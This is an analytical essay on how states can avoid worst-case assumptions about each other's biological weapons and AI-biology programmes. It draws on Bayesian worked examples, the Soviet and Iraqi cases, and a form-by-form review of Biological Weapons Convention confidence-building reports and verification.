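# How states can avoid worst-case assumptions about each other's AI and biological weapons programmes

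## Worst-case assumptions: how they arise and what would change them

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in a way that leaves both less safe. The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term in 1950, argued that this can happen even when no state is aggressive. States have no higher authority to protect them, so each builds up its strength to avoid depending on the goodwill of the others. The others cannot see its motives, so they prepare for the worst.

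Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether an observer can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. When attack is easier and the two postures look alike, even states that want only to be left alone will struggle to avoid an arms race.

Biology almost perfectly meets the condition that defensive and offensive work look alike. A team developing a plague vaccine has to grow plague, infect animals with it and study how it resists treatment, and a team developing a plague weapon does the same things for much of its programme. Whether biology meets the other condition, that attack has the advantage over defence, is harder to judge. Defences against biological attack are generally weak, which favours the attacker, but this matters only if an attack is worth making, and there is a serious argument, discussed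 below, that it rarely is.

### The argument in steps

Applied to biological weapons, the dilemma runs as follows.

1. Outsiders cannot see what a rival intends.
2. Its defensive work and its offensive work look alike from outside.
3. Being unprepared for a real programme costs far more than preparing for an imaginary one.
4. So a state that cannot rule out a programme hedges: it expands its own biodefence, studies the agents it fears, perhaps keeps a weapons option open.
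5. The rival, which sees only the outside of this hedge, has reason to suspect a programme, and starts again at step 1 with the roles reversed.

The first step describes the present fairly well. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop held in March 2026 by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants thought that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly could develop biological weapons, but they were much less sure that any of these states except North Korea intended to use them. China had declared in a 2020 defence paper that it had no interest in offensive biological weapons, and had said nothing publicly about them since. Participants could read that silence as a sign of new clandestine work or as a sign that nothing had changed. Some were sceptical about the size of the threat because little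 public information corroborates the official US assessments.

Steps 2 and 5 are the same claim about evidence. A state's hedge is dual-use, meaning that it could serve peaceful or hostile purposes, just like the activity it responds to, and it is usually secret too (some US biodefence projects are the standard example). The argument depends mostly on step 3, which almost nobody tries to measure.

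### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Nobody knows the real ones, and the point is only to see which of them matter.

State A puts the chance that state B has a biological weapons programme at 5%. Then B opens a secret centre where biologists and AI researchers work together. A estimates a 90% chance that a country with a weapons programme would build such a centre, and a 60% chance that a country without one would, whether for medicine, for biodefence or to protect commercial secrets.

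The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a state has a weapons programme, divided by its probability if the state has none. For the centre, this is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, which become 1.5 to 19, or about 7.3%. The centre looks sinister, but it should change A's opinion very little, because A thinks most states without a programme would have built it too.

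Suppose A loses 1 unit by hedging and 50 units if it leaves a programme unanswered, and that hedging prevents the entire 50-unit loss. If p is the chance of a programme, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50p. Hedging has the smaller expected loss when 50p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 2%.

So A hedges, but it would also have hedged at a probability of 5%, before the centre existed. A's officials will cite the centre, but the decision depends almost entirely on the ratio of 50 to 1. When the stakes are that uneven, even a calm state will prepare against rivals it thinks are more than 90% likely to be innocent.

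A would stop if the odds fell from 1.5:19 to 1:49, which corresponds to a probability of 2%. That is a reduction by a factor of about 3.9, so reassuring evidence must be about four times as likely to come from an innocent state as from a violator (a likelihood ratio of roughly a quarter).

Suppose B offers a visit to the centre, and an innocent B would satisfy the visitors 95% of the time. For the visit to move A below its threshold, a guilty B must satisfy them less than 25% of the time, so the visit has to expose about three violators in four. A statement of peaceful intent falls far short of this, since nearly every violator would make one too. Two measures would together be just enough if each is twice as likely to come out well for an innocent state as for a guilty one, provided that they are independent, so that a violator who passes one is no more likely to pass the other.

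The answer is sensitive to the cost ratio, as the table shows for a state that starts from 7.3%.

| Cost of an unanswered programme, in units of the hedge | State hedges above | How much likelier the evidence must be from an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | No evidence needed |
| 25 | 4% | About 2 times |
| 50 | 2% | About 4 times |
| 200 | 0.5% | About 16 times |

A state can land on the wrong row by leaving out one cost of hedging, which is that the hedge may frighten its rival into starting a programme that did not exist before. If that reaction costs the state as much as the hedge itself, the ratio falls from 50 to 25, which doubles the threshold to 4% and halves the reassurance needed. Herz's dilemma is at its worst when both sides ignore this cost.

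A state can also misread the evidence in two ways. The first is to misjudge how many innocent states would build a secret centre. If A had thought that only 30% would, the same building would have raised its estimate to nearly 14%. A country that knows little about how its rival normally runs science will tend to make this mistake, and ordinary scientific contact might correct it without inspections.

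The other mistake is to count one fact several times. Four independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise A's estimate from 5% to 21%. But if all four appear because B is secretive about everything, they are little more evidence than one sign, and A's estimate should be about 7%.

### Moscow after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the US offensive biological weapons programme. The United States then gave strong public reassurance by destroying its agents and munitions in front of domestic and foreign reporters, and began to turn its facilities over to civilian research. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans these weapons, in April 1972 and was in breach of it from the time it came into force in 1975.

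The explanation that fits the security dilemma is that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon had ended the US offensive programme. There is decent evidence that many people in the Soviet system had been told not to believe it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, draws on interviews he and Milton Leitenberg carried out with former Soviet weapons scientists. All those who had worked in the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings, where they were told that the United States was still doing offensive work and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found the briefings crude.

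In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a party of four to former US weapons facilities that were being converted into cancer laboratories. The conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the Army had left it. Petrovsky complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. It was poor evidence that the US had ended its programme, because a country that had merely moved its programme elsewhere could have shown him the same building. The visit also came too late to affect a decision made in 1971.

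Meanwhile, the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After November 1969, without other agencies' knowledge, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

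Leitenberg and Zilinskas discuss the deception's effects in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. Accounts of the book differ in emphasis from what Leitenberg told Congress two years later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the book calls the deception a horrendous mistake that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the anthrax programme in particular.

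In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) takes the opposite view, and more firmly. After interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and programme managers, he concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both views could be right if the false reports enlarged one part of a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. But both rest mostly on interviews. The Central Committee papers that researchers have obtained date from 1986 to 1992 and never mention the deception. That could be because it was unimportant, or because by then, fifteen years later, people had stopped talking about it.

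Against the idea that fear drove the programme there is first its age. It began in 1928, when by Leitenberg's account no other country had one. He also notes that Soviet intelligence never managed to locate the supposed American effort at any time between 1971 and 1992. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services must have known from raw reports that the US programme was over, even if they did not pass this down. (That is inference on his part. No document shows it.)

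The decision was apparently about research funding. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence in the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Several colleagues said he had little interest in weapons. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

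Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision. Only one refers to American biological weapons, namely that scientists persuaded the leadership it needed new techniques to match US efforts. The other five are an existing weapons bureaucracy, a civilian industry that could serve as cover, a military that wanted any new Western technology, a case for the weapons in war planning against both the United States and China, and a good chance of keeping the programme secret.

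Still, the allegation of an American programme was useful in Moscow. In the late 1960s the Soviet programme was stagnating, and part of the Defence Ministry wanted to get rid of it. Nixon's decision may well have helped that faction, since the Americans had given up these weapons as militarily useless. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, needed a counterargument, and Zilinskas thinks he found one in the claim that the United States had lied and moved its work into companies and universities, which senior officers could hardly disprove.

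This evidence suggests that ambition was the main motive for the programme and that fear helped win support for it. This is a reconstruction, because the contemporary documents remain classified and the scientists who talked were not cleared to know what the leadership thought. If it is right, better American evidence would not have changed the minds of Ovchinnikov or Smirnov, but it might have helped the people who opposed them unsuccessfully.

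Soviet leaders also knew from their own plans that a violator can renounce weapons in public and join a treaty, because they were about to sign a ban and break it. However well the Americans behaved, their gestures would therefore have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that Soviet leaders would have expected them about equally from a violator and from a state that complied.

### Baghdad in 2002

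The opposite error, a sincere but mistaken fear, is easier to document. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, that all the main parts of Iraq's offensive biological weapons programme were active, and that most were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the 2003 invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country, found no such programme. It reported in 2004 that Iraq appeared to have destroyed its undeclared weapons in the early 1990s, and that it had found no direct evidence of biological work for military purposes after 1996.

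The agencies' prior was reasonably far above 5%, because Iraq had run a real programme and hidden it for years from the UN inspectors who arrived in 1991. A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the main cause of the agencies' later error was heavy reliance on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile germ factories to German intelligence. Nearly a hundred reports from him reached Washington. The CIA did not get to question him in person until March 2004, and soon afterwards it withdrew his reporting as fabricated. Since all these reports came from one source, treating them as independent evidence repeats the mistake of the four secretive signs on a much larger scale.

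Analysts also tended to attribute the absence of evidence to Iraqi skill at concealment. On that reasoning, a search is as likely to find nothing in a guilty state as in an innocent one, so no search can reassure them. Some allowance for concealment is reasonable, and Iraq's past conduct justified it. But analysts have to limit that allowance beforehand by estimating how often such a search would miss a programme of the size they fear.

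Iraq's own conduct made matters worse. The Iraq Survey Group reported that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons. In June 2004 he told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. If this account is right, Iraq had a motive to look as though it had weapons even when it did not, and outsiders could infer much less from its refusals than they supposed. Any public reassurance Iraq gave the United States would also have given Iran evidence of Iraq's weakness.

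The claim that Saddam Hussein was bluffing about having banned weapons rests heavily on what he and his former officials said after the fact, when he was a prisoner and a clever bluff was a more flattering story than a muddle. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, working from Iraqi records, argued in 2020 that the truth was closer to a muddle. In her account, the regime had cheated before, feared that each admission would bring more punishment, and could not fully control what its own officials hid or disclosed. Both accounts may be right for different years, and both suggest that a state without banned weapons won't necessarily cooperate with inspectors.

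The worked example also assumed that hedging was cheap, whereas the American response to Iraq was an invasion. If a response does half as much harm as it prevents, the threshold is 50%, and a state needs to believe that the programme is more likely than not to exist before it acts. A probability high enough to justify vaccines and watchfulness can be far too low to justify a war. By March 2003 US officials were presenting the programme as established fact, so the question of whether it was likely enough to justify an invasion hardly arose.

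### Do fearful states really build biological weapons?

Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who have both written histories of biological weapons programmes, think that states mostly do not behave as this reasoning predicts. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025), they answer no and argue against the idea that advances in biology and AI will tempt some states into programmes and frighten others into following. They call this technological determinism, the belief that a technology brings about its own adoption whatever the politics and institutions around it.

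Cross and Carus argue that few states have pursued biological weapons mainly because the weapons are not much use. Only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than a hundred people and never had an effective weapon. The only large-scale use was by Japan, against China in the Second World War. Generals are not attracted to a weapon that nobody can aim or recall and whose effects nobody can properly test. Cross and Carus think this explains the low numbers better than any moral taboo does, since states gladly sign away weapons that seem useless.

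Programmes that did begin often had domestic causes. Influential scientists, including Frederick Banting in Canada and Ishii Shiro in Japan, lobbied for them, usually with only a vague idea of what the military would do with the result. For some programmes, the search for a purpose began only after they had been set up. Many programmes since 1945 belonged to security services and were used for assassination, which does not set off an arms race because few people notice it.

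Cross and Carus do not deny that fear has played a part. They grant that feared possession by an enemy motivated programmes, especially before the BWC, and that the Allies organised theirs in the Second World War to retaliate against a German attack that never came. But they doubt that fear was usually decisive. Americans accepted thin reports of German activity, they write, in order to justify a programme that leading scientists already wanted. (The resemblance to Moscow in 1971 is striking.)

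Past arms races involved battleships, bombers and missiles, which a rival could see and count. A rival cannot count a biological arsenal, because large programmes kept factories ready to produce on demand and mostly did without stockpiles. A state would therefore never know whether it had caught up. There has also been something close to a natural experiment, since Russia has accused the United States for ten years of running secret weapons laboratories. On the security dilemma model, some country should have reacted by starting a programme, but Cross and Carus find no evidence that any has.

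Other historians read the record differently. In a 2006 history of programmes since 1945, Malcolm Dando and colleagues listed intelligence about a rival's programme, even false intelligence, among the causes of new ones. Jeanne Guillemin found that suspicion of an armed enemy was a frequent justification for programmes, but this does little to settle the disagreement because a justification need not be a cause.

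The objection is strong on utility, and it bears directly on the third step of the argument. If biological weapons do little for whoever has them, an unanswered programme harms its neighbours less than they fear. At a ratio of 10 to 1, the state in the worked example would not hedge. Anyone who relies on a ratio like 50 to 1 needs to explain what the weapon would do.

The number of known programmes is weaker evidence. Cross and Carus report that programmes have not multiplied even though biology has advanced rapidly, but they also write that intelligence methods largely cannot detect covert programmes, especially small ones. If so, several new small programmes would probably go unnoticed, and the lack of an observed increase is only mild evidence against one. The Russian experiment is also weak evidence, because Cross and Carus say world opinion mostly rejected the accusations, and so it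 cannot show how governments behave when they believe such a claim.

A worst-case assumption can do harm even if no state builds a biological weapon in response. Iraq's adversaries wrongly believed it had anthrax, and they responded with war rather than with biological weapons of their own. States can also hedge with secret research or sanctions, and a count of weapons programmes would miss most of these responses. The forecast that there will be no biological arms race may well be right, but much of the damage could still happen.

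Their account also suggests where telling evidence might come from. Research and development looks the same whether or not it is meant to produce weapons, but a large military programme needs dedicated units, training, exercises and written doctrine, which a vaccine institute does not. AI has not changed this much so far. Cross and Carus cite Cambridge researchers who think AI may help most with designing an agent, which somebody still has to test in the physical world. Small covert programmes can do without most of these military preparations, so the evidence is best for large programmes, which are the hardest to hide anyway.

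### Openness, and the cases where suspicion is right

When evidence is ambiguous, more information about biological research can give states a better picture of each other's intent and so guard against worst-case assumptions, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues argue in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. They think this information is unlikely to dissuade a state from a weapons programme on its own. They also want channels through which states can ask about what they have seen and resolve their concerns, and a means of investigating when the answers do not satisfy them. The source of the information, they add, matters as much as its content. A Western research group that finds something suspicious in open data will not persuade a government that regards the West as an adversary, and presumably will not reassure it either.

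Nathan Paxton, who edited the collection, and Jaime Yassif sum this up in their introduction to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) by calling transparency necessary but not sufficient. That it isn't sufficient is well supported, but calling it necessary goes further than the chapter does. The arithmetic above suggests one exception. A state with good vaccines, early detection and reliable treatment has less to lose from another state's hidden programme, and may be able to tolerate its doubts. But building those defences means more work on dangerous pathogens, which looks from outside like step 4 of the argument, so the state still tends to need openness to avoid alarming others.

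But suspicion is sometimes correct. The same introduction cites a count by Carus of 44 states suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme, three only considered one, and 18 probably never did. Suspicions in the public record were therefore right about half the time, much more often than the 5% in the worked example. The count covers a century, most of it before the treaty, and leaves out states that nobody suspected. Governments have also both overestimated and underestimated programmes. According to Cross and Carus, the Allies overrated Germany's programme and had no idea of the extent of Japan's, and the United States grossly underestimated the Soviet programme in the last years of the Cold War.

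Reassuring a state is therefore not useful in itself. Suppose the state that puts the probability of a violation at 7.3% receives a certificate that violators can obtain as easily as anyone else. If it relaxes its precautions as a result, it exchanges a certain loss of 1 for an expected loss of about 3.7, so the certificate has done harm. A useful measure must be one that violators would often fail, which means it will sometimes confirm the worst-case assumption.

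Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory, convinced the West that the Soviet biological weapons programme existed after he defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, Leitenberg records, US and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister on as many as fifteen occasions. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, but his denials were not evidence either way, because an innocent leader would have said the same. British and American officials debriefed Pasechnik themselves, and further defectors from the programme followed him. Curveball, an Iraqi defector, also described secret germ factories, but the CIA accepted his account at second hand and no independent witness ever confirmed it.

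## Declarations: the annual reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

Gorbachev's denials were worth so little partly because they were so general. A government that gives a laboratory's address, staff and floor area makes claims that others may be able to disprove. BWC members have exchanged such details every year since 1987, in reports known as confidence-building measures (CBMs).

Diplomats avoid calling these reports declarations, a word they reserve for compulsory reports under treaties with inspectors, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Daniel Feakes, who heads the BWC's small secretariat, told members in August 2025 that these confidence-building measures (CBMs) are neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, and were not designed for assessing compliance. (His briefing appears in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic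 transcript of the meeting.) But the treaty has no other formal transparency tool, so a suspicious government will still look in them for signs of compliance.

### From four topics to six forms

Members created the system in 1986 at the Second Review Conference, one of the meetings they usually hold every five years to take decisions about the treaty. The aim was "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The reports first covered four topics: laboratories, unusual outbreaks, scientific publications and contacts between scientists. In 1991 members added biodefence, past weapons programmes, national laws and vaccine factories. In 2011 they made some small revisions and dropped the form on scientific contacts, but the reports have otherwise changed little since 1991. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024) point out in *BWC confidence-building measures* that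 the designers had in mind a large, secret state programme making weapons for the battlefield.

The treaty does not mention the reports. The 1986 review conference decided that members "are to implement" them and described them as politically binding. Members have disagreed ever since about what that means. Some argue that a review conference's consensus decisions bind everyone, just as its decisions on annual dues do. Others hold that the reports are voluntary because they have no legal mandate. In practice, a government that does not submit a report faces no penalty.

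Several delegations want to settle the argument by making the reports mandatory, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), one of Richard Guthrie's daily accounts of the treaty's meetings. From 1995 to 2001, the BWC Ad Hoc Group negotiated an inspection protocol that members never adopted. Its draft would have legally required states to declare biodefence facilities every year, and to declare past programmes if they had not already reported them.

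Each report covers the previous calendar year and is due on 15 April. A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for any of the six forms.

| Form | What a member reports | The suspicion behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment: name, address, funding, size of the containment area | A laboratory equipped for the most dangerous agents is developing weapons |
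| A, part 2 | Biodefence programmes: aims, funding and contractors, and each facility's staff, floor area and agents studied | Biodefence is a cover for offensive work |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern of disease | An agent has escaped from a secret laboratory |
| C | Policy on publishing research and sharing knowledge | Scientists are doing work they may not talk about |
| E | Laws and rules on weapons, exports and the handling of pathogens | The government tolerates weapons work or cannot stop it |
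| F | Offensive and defensive research programmes since 1946 | An old weapons programme has survived |
| G | Factories that make human vaccines, and the diseases they cover | A factory could switch to growing an agent in bulk |

Form B is the clearest example of a specific suspicion shaping the system. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but from 1980 the United States publicly suspected that the anthrax came from a weapons facility. The two governments still disagreed when the convention's members met in 1986.

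Some forms have lost much of their purpose. Disease-reporting websites now publish news of outbreaks within days, and anyone can search databases of scientific papers, so Forms B and C mostly repeat public information months late. Forms A and G rely on floor space, staff numbers and factories, but biologists can now do some work on a small scale that once required large quantities of a pathogen.

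### Who reports, and who reads the reports

Each year for more than thirty years, most members submitted no report. The number reporting first passed half the membership in 2021. It reached 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's secretariat, wrote in a 2025 background paper for a UN conference that 108 of the 189 members had reported by 12 September and that it expected another record that year.

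Even in the record year, about two members in five submitted no report. Feakes told the August meeting that 63 states had reported in each of the past six years, and that the number that had never reported had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. He attributed much of the improvement to training paid for by voluntary donations, and warned that reporting could fall again if the donations stopped.

All members can read every report, but outsiders can read one only if the government that wrote it agrees. In 2025, about 35% of reports were public. Some reports may remain restricted through oversight. Several people told Shearer and colleagues that a state may have restricted its first report years ago and never reconsidered.

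Few officials seem to read other countries' reports. At a workshop in late 2024, the secretariat polled about 60 of the national officials who handle the treaty. Only 7% regularly looked at other members' reports, while 29% never did and 30% hardly ever did. The poll probably understates how closely governments study the countries they worry about, because intelligence analysts do that work and were presumably not at the workshop. But it suggests that most members would not notice a strange entry in a report by a country they did not already suspect.

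The secretariat has neither the staff nor the mandate to analyse the reports. Language is another obstacle, because members may write in any of the six official UN languages. One interviewee recalled an estimate that translating all the reports by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half the treaty's annual budget. A website introduced in 2024 offers machine translation, but when Shearer and colleagues wrote, the translation worked only for public reports because it relied on outside software.

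Their study is the fullest recent account of how the system works. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they interviewed 53 people from 24 countries, 38 of whom belonged to or worked with a national delegation. Many interviewees worried about errors and omissions in the reports, some of them deliberate. They thought a government was unlikely to reveal anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out. They also described innocent causes of errors, such as different ideas of what counts as biodefence, poor translation, and officials who do not know which laboratories their own country has.

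These are opinions from people willing to be interviewed, and eleven member states declined. The researchers also didn't check any country's report against what was really there. So nobody has a good estimate of how often honest governments make mistakes in their reports, which anyone who finds an error needs in order to interpret it.

### What Russia admitted in 1992

Russia inherited the Soviet biological weapons programme soon after members adopted Form F, which covers past programmes. By then Pasechnik's revelations had made a flat denial hard to sustain. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a "lag" in carrying out the treaty, and in April he banned offensive work by decree. In its Form F that year, Russia admitted to an offensive programme that had run from 1946 to March 1992, which amounted to acknowledging seventeen years of violations.

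Russia's account of the Soviet programme is probably the most important disclosure any state has made through the CBM system. In later reports, however, the US government judged it incomplete and misleading in places. According to the US, the Soviet programme had produced agents on a massive scale, put them into weapons and stockpiled them, but Russia admitted to much less. The State Department also complained for years that Russia had never satisfactorily documented whether it had destroyed what was left of the programme or turned it to peaceful use, as Article II of the treaty requires.

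The admission is excellent evidence that the Soviet programme had existed, since hardly any state that never had a programme would confess to one. But in 1992 other governments mainly wanted to know whether the programme had stopped, and a partial confession is much weaker evidence of that. Russia would have had reason to admit what Pasechnik had already revealed whether it had closed everything or meant to keep something. If it had closed everything, it would have been more likely to add details that outsiders did not know and could go and check, and by the American account it gave too few of these.

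According to the United Nations transcript, a Russian delegate told the August 2025 meeting that his country had taken part in the exchange every year since it began in 1987. If he is right, the Soviet Union submitted reports for five years while running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### An AI-biology programme, form by form

Suppose state B, which built the secret centre in the earlier worked example, decides to report it honestly. The centre has a high-containment laboratory for live viruses, a robotic laboratory at a lower safety level that makes and tests proteins, and a computing hall. In the hall, B's researchers use public genetic sequences and the centre's own unpublished measurements to train a biological design tool that proposes changes to viral proteins. A factory across the road makes influenza vaccine.

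B's officials start with part 1 of Form A, where they enter the high-containment laboratory, its address, its funding and the size of its containment area. They leave out the robotic laboratory, because this part concentrates on the highest level of containment, and the computing hall, because it has no containment. Several people Shearer and colleagues interviewed said that a good deal of high-risk research takes place at lower levels of containment.

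The contents of part 2 depend on which ministry funds the centre. If the defence ministry funds it and B regards the work as biodefence, the officials summarise the programme and describe the facility. A conscientious official might mention the design tool in a sentence, but the form does not require it. If the science ministry funds the same work as medical research, the officials can leave the centre out of part 2.

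Officials have nothing to report on Form B unless there has been an unusual outbreak. On Form C they can state that the centre publishes its results, and perhaps list a paper about the design tool, but they do not hand over the tool or its unpublished training data. On Form E they list State B's laws on pathogens and exports, and they might add a law on AI models if they thought it relevant. Form F covers past programmes, and Form G covers the vaccine factory.

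A rival reading an entirely honest report therefore learns of a laboratory and a factory, both of which it could probably have found from satellite images and company websites. The report does not cover what the design tool can do, what data went into it, who may use it or how much computing power B has.

In *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, a 2025 study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues distinguish a state's capacity (its buildings, equipment, staff and money) from its capability (the knowledge to use them) and its intent. They think confidence-building measures (CBMs) are best at revealing capacity, which is often the easiest of the three to see but does not by itself show that a weapons programme exists. An AI tool for biological design adds mainly to capability.

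No form covers AI models, so B would leave the design tool out whether or not it had a weapons programme. The omission therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change State A's estimate. If B had left out the high-containment laboratory, that would be some evidence of a weapons programme, because the form plainly covers it.

### What an unchecked report is worth

State A will stop hedging only if it sees evidence that is about four times as likely to come from an innocent state as from a violator. The fact that a state has submitted its annual report is much weaker evidence than that. Many innocent governments don't report because they lack the staff, and the Soviet Union, which was violating the convention, apparently reported every year.

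A report is more useful when A can compare it with satellite images, scientific papers, purchasing records and its own intelligence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a guilty B leaves its weapons laboratory off the form and that A's search finds the laboratory 40% of the time. Suppose also that clerical errors produce a mismatch in 10% of reports, whether B is innocent or guilty. A would then find no mismatch 90% of the time if B is innocent and 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6) if B is guilty. Finding no mismatch therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and lowers A's estimate from 7.3% to about 4.5%, still above the 2% at which A would relax. To bring the estimate below 2%, the search would have to find the hidden laboratory about three-quarters of the time.

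A mismatch is more informative here. It occurs 46% of the time if B is guilty and 10% of the time if B is innocent, so it raises A's estimate to about 27%. If clerical slips affected 40% of reports instead of 10%, a clean result would lower A's estimate by as much as before, though fewer innocent states would get one. A mismatch would occur 64% of the time if B were guilty and 40% of the time if B were innocent, so it would raise A's estimate to only about 11%. When honest governments report carelessly, violators can more easily pass off their omissions as mistakes.

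Governments that say they are complying sometimes leave activities out of their reports deliberately. In September 2001 *New York Times* journalists revealed that US agencies had secretly built a small germ-production plant from commercial parts and tested a copy of a Soviet-designed bomblet. The United States described the projects as biodefence but had not included them in its CBMs. A rival that finds a secret site missing from a report therefore has reason to ask about it, but weaker reason to conclude that the site makes weapons.

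Consistency from year to year is weak evidence that a state's reports are true, because a false report is easy to repeat. Many officials prepare each report by updating the last one, and they can declare "nothing new to declare" by ticking one box. Changes are more informative. For example, it is worth asking about a biodefence contractor that disappears from the form while still advertising for staff. Many changes will still have ordinary explanations, such as a new official preparing the report. In the 2024 poll, 42% of the officials had been preparing reports for only one or two years.

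Voluntary peer review goes further by letting foreign experts question the officials responsible for the report. France proposed the idea in 2011 and held the first exercise in Paris in December 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg organised one together two years later. Some governments value these exercises as a way to test ideas for future verification, while others think they distract from negotiating a binding system. In August 2025, delegations were still arguing over whether to mention such measures in the text of the Working Group, a body that members set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the treaty.

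A state's offer to host a review may be stronger evidence of its innocence than what the visitors see. If one in five innocent states would volunteer but only one in twenty violators would, an innocent state is four times as likely to volunteer, which is just enough for state A. Declining would mean very little, because most innocent states would decline too. The offer remains useful evidence only while violators are nervous about volunteering. The host chooses the guests and the programme, so a violator that had watched a few reviews pass politely might decide that it could safely host one too.

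### Proposals for better forms

New questions take officials time to answer, and reformers worry that governments will submit fewer reports if the forms get harder. Shearer and colleagues therefore suggest replacing some questions instead of only adding more. Governments could describe their important research programmes, including those at lower levels of containment, and spend less effort reporting floor space and vaccine factories. They could explain how they enforce their laws instead of listing the laws. The researchers doubt there is time to write new forms before the next review conference in 2027, and propose a dedicated group for 2028 to 2031.

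Interviewees warned that listing every laboratory below the highest level could be prohibitively difficult for countries with a large research sector and for those with few officials. This is a good objection, but it applies less to a short account of the riskiest programmes. Each government would, however, decide for itself which programmes those were.

Other proposals concern what happens after a report arrives. Switzerland wants the secretariat, which now only counts the reports, to compile factual information from them. Iran wants any such compilation to exclude open sources. Excluding them would remove the cross-checking that gives the reports much of their value as evidence. Shearer and colleagues favour a friendly way for members to ask each other about puzzling entries, less formal than consultations under Article V of the treaty. Governments might see this as an audit and stop reporting.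 But 77% of officials in the secretariat's poll saw value in discussing the reports collectively, so the fear may be exaggerated, at least as it applies to the people who fill them in.

Japan has promoted a gentler start for newcomers, who could send one or two forms at first and add the others later. This should increase the number of reports. For a state like A it does little, because most of the countries that have never reported are not the ones it is worried about. (It does have one indirect benefit, which is that officials who compile a report find out what their own laboratories are doing and can answer questions about it.)

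Very few proposals name a specific change to the forms. The best known is Russia's, which calls for reports on military biological work abroad and on animal vaccine factories. Several interviewees thought Russia's motives were political. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that the Working Group provisionally agreed its text on confidence-building measures in August 2026, after a facilitator tried to balance changes to the forms against voluntary measures. The Working Group's last session is due in December.

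None of these changes would cover AI models. Ireland told the August 2025 meeting that the reports should capture technological developments, but did not propose a form for them. Stiefel and colleagues recommend modernising the CBMs, but they propose AI as a tool for analysing public information about biological work.

The easiest addition would probably be a question in the biodefence part of Form A about whether the programme trains biological design tools, and on what kinds of pathogen data. A violator could answer falsely, and a foreign government would find this harder to detect than a hidden laboratory, since a computing hall looks much the same from outside whatever is running in it. The question would also miss civilian and commercial models, which may well be the majority. Its main benefit would be that a government could no longer leave out a biodefence model without making a false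 statement. A defector or a leaked document could then show that a report was false, whereas today they could show only that it was incomplete in a way the rules allow.

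## Visits and inspections: what verification can and cannot show

Verification means gathering and checking evidence to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. Its most demanding form is sending inspectors inside a facility, and a government that lied about its computing hall could go undetected until that happened. What inspectors can establish depends on what they are trying to find out. Nuclear inspectors mostly check whether any plutonium or enriched uranium is missing, which they can do by weighing and counting. The BWC bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, so an inspector who finds a flask of anthrax bacteria still has to work out what it is for.

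Arms control treaties use on-site checks in three situations.

| Type of check | What sets it off | Question for the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Routine visit | A schedule or a random draw, with no accusation | Does this site match what the state declared? |
| Challenge inspection | Another state's suspicion about a particular site | Is anyone doing banned work here? |
| Investigation of alleged use | A reported attack | Did someone use a weapon, and which one? |

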